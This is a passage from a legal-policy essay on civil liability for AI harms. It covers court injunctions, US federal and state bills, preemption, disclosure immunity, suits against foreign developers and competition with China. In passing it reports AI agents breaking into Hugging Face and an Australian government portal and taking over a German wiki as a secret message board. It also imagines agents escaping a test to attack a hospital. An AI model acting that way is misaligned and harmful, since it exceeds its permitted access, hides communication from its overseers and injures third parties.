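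Delay is a real drawback of these orders. In a separate opinion in *Heckler*, Judge George MacKinnon warned that lawsuits crippling genetic engineering would be a "national catastrophe". The frost experiment started about three years late, which inconvenienced the scientists but was not a catastrophe. A three-year delay would matter much more to an AI company in a race, which is a good reason to keep orders short and appeals fast.

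Developers would also argue that code is speech, and under the First Amendment courts are especially reluctant to block speech in advance. Federal appeals courts have accepted that code can be speech. But in *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. An order to stop training should be easier to defend, since it restricts how a company uses its computers and leaves it free to publish its ideas. An order against releasing a model's weights is closer to censorship, though a judge in 1979 did temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another publication printed similar information.

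National security could defeat an order more easily. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar, holding that the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales. The government could likewise argue that its need for a model for defence outweighed the possible harm. It could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can end a case. Courts still review military projects, though. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985) describes a ruling that faulted the Army's environmental assessment of a laboratory for testing biological agents in Utah. A statute could let judges and lawyers with security clearance see secret evidence, and require the president to sign any exemption personally.

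The same power can also stop development. In Aguirre's example of how his caps might begin, the executive branch cites national security in asking companies to halt any new training run that might exceed the cap. A president who wanted a pause could act faster than any plaintiff. A judge's power to order a pause matters most when the president does not want one, which is also when the government is most likely to oppose the order in court.

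## Civil liability bills, federal preemption and developers abroad

No US legislature has passed the kind of statute Aguirre's plan needs, but several bills contain parts of the plan. The most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft Trump America AI Act in March 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act in October. New Jersey's Assembly is considering A5607, which would treat chatbots as consumer products.

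The table compares these four with Aguirre's plan and the Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). A dash means that published accounts of the bill do not settle the point.

| | Fault standard | Joint and several liability | Victims who never used the system | Contractual waivers | Injunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Strict | Yes, including hosts | Covered | Not addressed | A judge can halt a dangerous system |
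| Institute's model bill | Strict, for catastrophes only | Among frontier developers | Covered | Void | State attorney general |
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, or strict liability for defects | Each company's own portion | Covered | Unenforceable | Attorneys general and individuals |
| Blackburn draft | Negligence, or strict liability | If developer and operator both contributed | – | Unenforceable | – |
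| CLAIM Act draft | Liability despite reasonable care | – | Covered | – | – |
| New Jersey A5607 | Liability despite reasonable care | – | The duty protects users | – | – |

### The AI LEAD Act

Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim could win by showing that the developer took too little care over the design or the warnings, or broke an express promise about the system. The developer would also be liable if the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if it took all possible care. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer, says the bill would overturn the view of most US courts that electronic data is not a product.

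Strict liability for a defect is still narrower than strict liability for an activity, because the victim must prove that the system was defective as well as that it caused her harm. The bill does not define a defect for the strict claim. For a claim of careless design, she normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If a court applied that test to the strict claim too, a developer could argue that nobody knows how to build a safer system that is equally capable. The strict claim would then fail in the case that most concerns Weil, a disaster caused by a careful developer's system.

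The bill probably goes further than the common law on misuse. Under the bill, a system can be defective because it is dangerous when people misuse it in a foreseeable way, so a developer could not simply blame the criminal who asked it for help with a pathogen.

The Hugging Face break-in shows gaps in the bill. The strict liability claim depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The bill also lets only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. It defines a "person" to include companies but does not use that word in this provision, so Hugging Face apparently could not sue. This may be a drafting mistake, because the heading of the section on developers' liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

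The wording on joint liability almost contradicts itself. If a developer and an operator both contributed to the harm, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds like ordinary several liability. Victims get more help from a separate rule, under which the operator can owe everything the developer would have owed if the developer is absent from the lawsuit because it is insolvent or a US court cannot reach it.

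The bill makes waivers unenforceable in both the developer's contracts with operators and the terms users accept. Unlike the institute's model bill, it does not expressly forbid operators to indemnify the developer. It allows injunctions for "a violation" of the liability rules, but every claim under those rules requires harm. A judge could probably use the bill to order a company to stop repeating an injury, but probably not to halt a training run before anyone was hurt.

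The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system so broadly that it includes spam filters and satellite navigation apps. It would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that this raises due process concerns. Retroactive liability would also do nothing for deterrence, since a new law cannot change decisions companies have already made. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set American AI back.

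The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The tracking site PolicyRisk lists two more cosponsors since March 2026 but no votes. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead any new attempt.

### The other bills

Blackburn's draft closely resembles the AI LEAD Act, including the rule that a victim need not prove an alternative design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft of nearly 300 pages that also covers copyright, child safety and data centres. Developers of advanced AI who refused a mandatory federal evaluation could face fines of at least $1 million a day, whether or not their systems had hurt anyone. This provision might restrain dangerous development more than the liability rules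 would. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote on 20 March.

Trahan's draft bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, comes closest to Aguirre's position on fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do. Stanciuc also quotes Weil's warning about the gap such a bill would fill: an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released the bill as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. She would still have to introduce it formally.

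A5607 has advanced further than any of these. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill passed an Assembly committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and then went to the Appropriations Committee. It still needs to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature, but the legislative session runs until January 2028. The bill would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that using a chatbot does not injure the user, and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care.

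That duty would help a family if a chatbot had encouraged their son to kill himself. It would not obviously help a hospital attacked by an escaped agent, because the hospital was not using the chatbot. The bill would also generally require companies to delete chat logs within two years, which would protect users' privacy but could destroy records that a victim needs to prove causation. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a second model bill, would make frontier developers keep logs and test results for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

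### State bills on advanced AI

Rhode Island's 2025 bill S 358 was aimed at the cases that A5607 leaves out. It would have made developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model. The victim would have had to show that the model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it, and the rule would have applied where the user had not intended the conduct. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing the bill.

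The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* follows the AI LEAD Act on careless design, poor warnings and broken promises, but its official synopsis does not mention the strict liability claim.

The frontier AI laws that states have passed are weaker. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Each state can fine companies that break its law, but neither law gives people injured by a model a new right to sue.

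The institute's model bill is an attempt to change this, and its definition of "developer" may go further than its drafters intended. The definition includes any "person" who controls a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over training or release. Passive investors and most board members are exempt, but a victim's lawyer could argue that a hands-on chief executive fits the definition and is therefore personally strictly liable, even without the serious fault that Aguirre would require. The bill also lets the state attorney general ask for an injunction, but sets no threshold for how dangerous a system must be before a judge may grant one.

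Even a good state statute would be a weak deterrent if it covered only harm within the state. In the earlier example, a company expected a $10 billion profit from a system with an expected public loss of $20 billion. If the harm were spread evenly across the US population and only one state, with an eighth of that population, made the company strictly liable, the company would expect to pay $2.5 billion and would still go ahead. To avoid this problem, the institute's bill also covers harm elsewhere if the model was available in the state. Developers would certainly challenge that clause as an attempt by one state to govern the whole country.

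### Preemption

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, either expressly or by passing a statute that conflicts with it. Nearly all US tort law is state law, so one sentence in a federal AI statute could abolish both a new strict liability rule and the negligence claims that victims have now.

Whether injured people can still win damages under state law depends largely on how Congress words that sentence. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. A federal statute barred states from adding "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that an award of damages imposes a requirement. The patient lost, although the statute did not mention lawsuits. The next year, in *Wyeth v Levine*, the court allowed a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection to keep her award against the manufacturer. The federal government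 had approved the drug's warning label, but the statute on medicines had no clause barring states from adding requirements.

#### The Great American AI Act

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of this bill on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they cited the need for greater uniformity as one reason. The Fulcrum gives the example of a worker fired by an algorithm, who has different legal options in Colorado than in a state with no AI law.

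*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft bill would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after which the override would expire. States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, and victims would keep their common-law remedies, including product liability claims. In Roll Call (2026), Trahan stressed that the sponsors wanted comments before introducing the bill.

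The draft would therefore protect ordinary negligence claims. It could preempt a state version of Aguirre's plan, because classifying the *creation* of a covered system as abnormally dangerous looks like regulating model development specifically. The part about operating a system would probably survive. A state supreme court ruling that extended *Rylands v Fletcher* to AI training should also survive, because it would be common law, but few courts are likely to take that step on their own initiative. The institute's model bill declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law of this State". Its lawyers could argue that this wording makes the claim a common-law remedy, and developers would reply that the legislature had created the claim.

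Three years is a long time to suspend a rule whose main advantage over regulation is speed. In return, the draft would provide some of the institutions that Aguirre's plan lacks. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed organisations to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks, and these organisations could also review the safety cases on which his safe harbours depend. If Congress passed the CLAIM Act alongside this draft, federal strict liability could replace the suspended state liability.

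The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give victims stronger protection. Blackburn's draft would preserve "generally applicable" law, including the common law. A state statute written only for frontier AI is not generally applicable, so it could be preempted unless another part of her draft protected it.

#### White House policy

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

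The legal experts Eastland consulted doubt that existing law is strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

The administration has also tried to limit what states can do. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot preempt state law alone, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress, among other things, to stop states penalising developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully. If Congress agreed and a court treated damages as a penalty, much as the Supreme Court treated them as a requirement in *Riegel*, a state could not make a developer pay after a terrorist used its model to create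 a pathogen. That would remove one of the most important cases from the liability system that Bessent recommends.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the opposite of Aguirre's plan in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act covers AI that doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and other professionals use in their work. According to NBC News Clone, a site that adapts NBC's stories, the bill would shield developers from many civil lawsuits if they met disclosure requirements, including publishing documents that explain how the model behaves and where it fails. Developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection.

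Suppose a diagnostic model misses a tumour because its developer tested it carelessly. If the developer had published the required documents, the patient could sue only the doctor. This makes some sense, because a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its answers. But a doctor cannot check for a fault that the developer never looked for, and immunity from negligence claims gives the developer less reason to look.

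Aguirre's safe harbours also reward developers for producing documents, but a developer that qualifies for one can still be held liable for negligence. Lummis's bill would also shield a developer that publishes the required documents from negligence claims. Her bill would have little effect on the disasters that worry Aguirre, because it covers AI that advises professionals, not an agent that breaks into a power grid. But it could set a precedent for a broader immunity that would apply to such disasters. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January, when Lummis also leaves the Senate.

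### Suing across borders

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents harmed people outside the US. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says OpenAI has admitted that its agents took over a German wiki to use as a secret message board and broke into a non-public Medicare portal belonging to the Australian government. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran argues that such harm is inherent in the way companies supply AI across borders, while liability law mostly applies within individual countries.

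Foreign victims can try suing in the US, where an American developer has its money. But judges can send a case abroad if they think a foreign court is more suitable. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims to India, where the company settled for $470 million. If half of the harm from a system would fall abroad and those victims could recover nothing, even perfect strict liability at home would make the developer pay for only half of the risk.

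#### Getting a foreign developer into court

A US state court can hear any claim against a company headquartered or incorporated in the state. Otherwise, the claim must relate to something the company deliberately did in the state, such as selling its products. In *J McIntyre Machinery v Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in an English-made metal shearing machine. The manufacturer sold its machines to Americans through a distributor, but the Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case because the company had not targeted that state.

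If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test in Shenzhen and attacked a hospital in Newark, the company could argue that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction because it had never aimed anything at the state. That argument would be much harder to make if the company sold subscriptions to people in New Jersey. The institute's model bill would cover the hospital's loss, but a state statute cannot give the state's courts more power than the Constitution allows.

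Congress has more freedom than the states to give courts jurisdiction over foreign defendants. In *Fuld v Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that made two Palestinian organisations answer terrorism claims in US courts, and held that the Constitution limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less tightly than that of state courts. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers before offering a product in the US. Developers without an agent could not deploy there, and the attorney general could seek an injunction. The bill does not say that appointing an agent amounts to accepting a US court's jurisdiction, and it would be useful to add this.

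#### Collecting the money

A US court can seize a foreign company's assets in the US, but it needs another country's help to reach assets abroad. In the 1980s, a Texas court awarded more than $15 million to workers harmed by asbestos from the English company Cape Industries, which had no assets left in the US. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award because Cape itself had not been present in the US, even though a subsidiary had marketed its asbestos there.

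Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest. They would have an obvious reason to refuse if a judgment threatened to bankrupt one of China's leading AI companies. Germany's highest civil court has refused to enforce American punitive damages, so the punitive damages Weil proposes for uninsurable risk might be unenforceable even in a friendly country.

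#### Open models and relocation

The developer of an open-weight model may have no American office, customer or bank account. Because the institute's bill exempts the American businesses that use such a model, victims may have nobody from whom they can collect damages if the developer is in China. The bill would also give Chinese models an advantage over American ones, because American developers would have to charge enough to cover their liability.

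The AI LEAD Act handles this better because an American business that used the Chinese model could owe whatever the absent developer would have owed. The business would have to weigh that risk against the model's low price. The rule has no effect when an untraceable criminal runs the model.

An American developer would gain little by moving abroad while it still sold to Americans, because those sales would give US courts jurisdiction over it and assets to seize. Moving would make more sense for a company that wanted to build a covered system for its own use. That company would still have to move its staff and data centres to a country willing to accept the danger, and persuade its investors to agree.

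### Competition with China

Opponents of liability argue that if the US makes its developers pay for the harm they cause and China does not, China will build the most powerful systems first. The world would then, they say, face the same danger from a country with less reason to listen to American victims.

How strong this argument is depends on whether stopping an American project causes a Chinese one. Suppose an American system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a Chinese company would build a similar one with a 3% chance. If the Chinese company would go ahead anyway, stopping the American project removes a 1% risk. If it would go ahead only because the American company had stopped, the risk rises to 3%. In general, stopping the American project makes the world safer if

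*q* < *p*₁ / *p*₂

where *q* is the probability that stopping it brings about a foreign project that would not otherwise have happened, *p*₁ is the risk from the American project and *p*₂ is the risk from the foreign one. Here, *q* must be below one in three. Chinese companies also learn from American models and compete with them, so a slower American leader could mean slower Chinese progress. This calculation counts only accidents, however. Someone who mainly fears that China would use AGI to dominate other countries will want a much lower *q*.

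Supporters reply that the US can put pressure on developers it cannot sue. Chinese companies want American customers, and Congress could make them accept US jurisdiction and carry insurance before selling there. The US has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It could attach similar conditions to export licences, for example by requiring buyers to deposit money that victims could claim. The Institute for Law & AI would use trade limits to obtain an agreement with China on the pace of development. It notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for a slowdown, which makes it harder to claim that only the companies' opponents want restraint.

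Each kind of pressure has limits. Excluding a company from the market does not stop it from training a model for customers elsewhere, or for the Chinese government. Chip restrictions weaken as China makes better chips, and a licence cannot add conditions to chips that a company already has. American politicians may also lose interest. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

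A treaty would avoid the competitive disadvantage, and nuclear law provides a model. The Paris Convention makes the operator of a reactor liable to victims in all member countries. It normally gives sole jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the accident happened, and requires the other members to enforce those courts' judgments. The rule on courts would need to change for AI, since an accident could begin in a data centre in one country and do damage in many others. Tran looks to such arrangements for a global compensation system but recognises that the AI race makes governments reluctant to cooperate. China has not joined any of the nuclear liability conventions.
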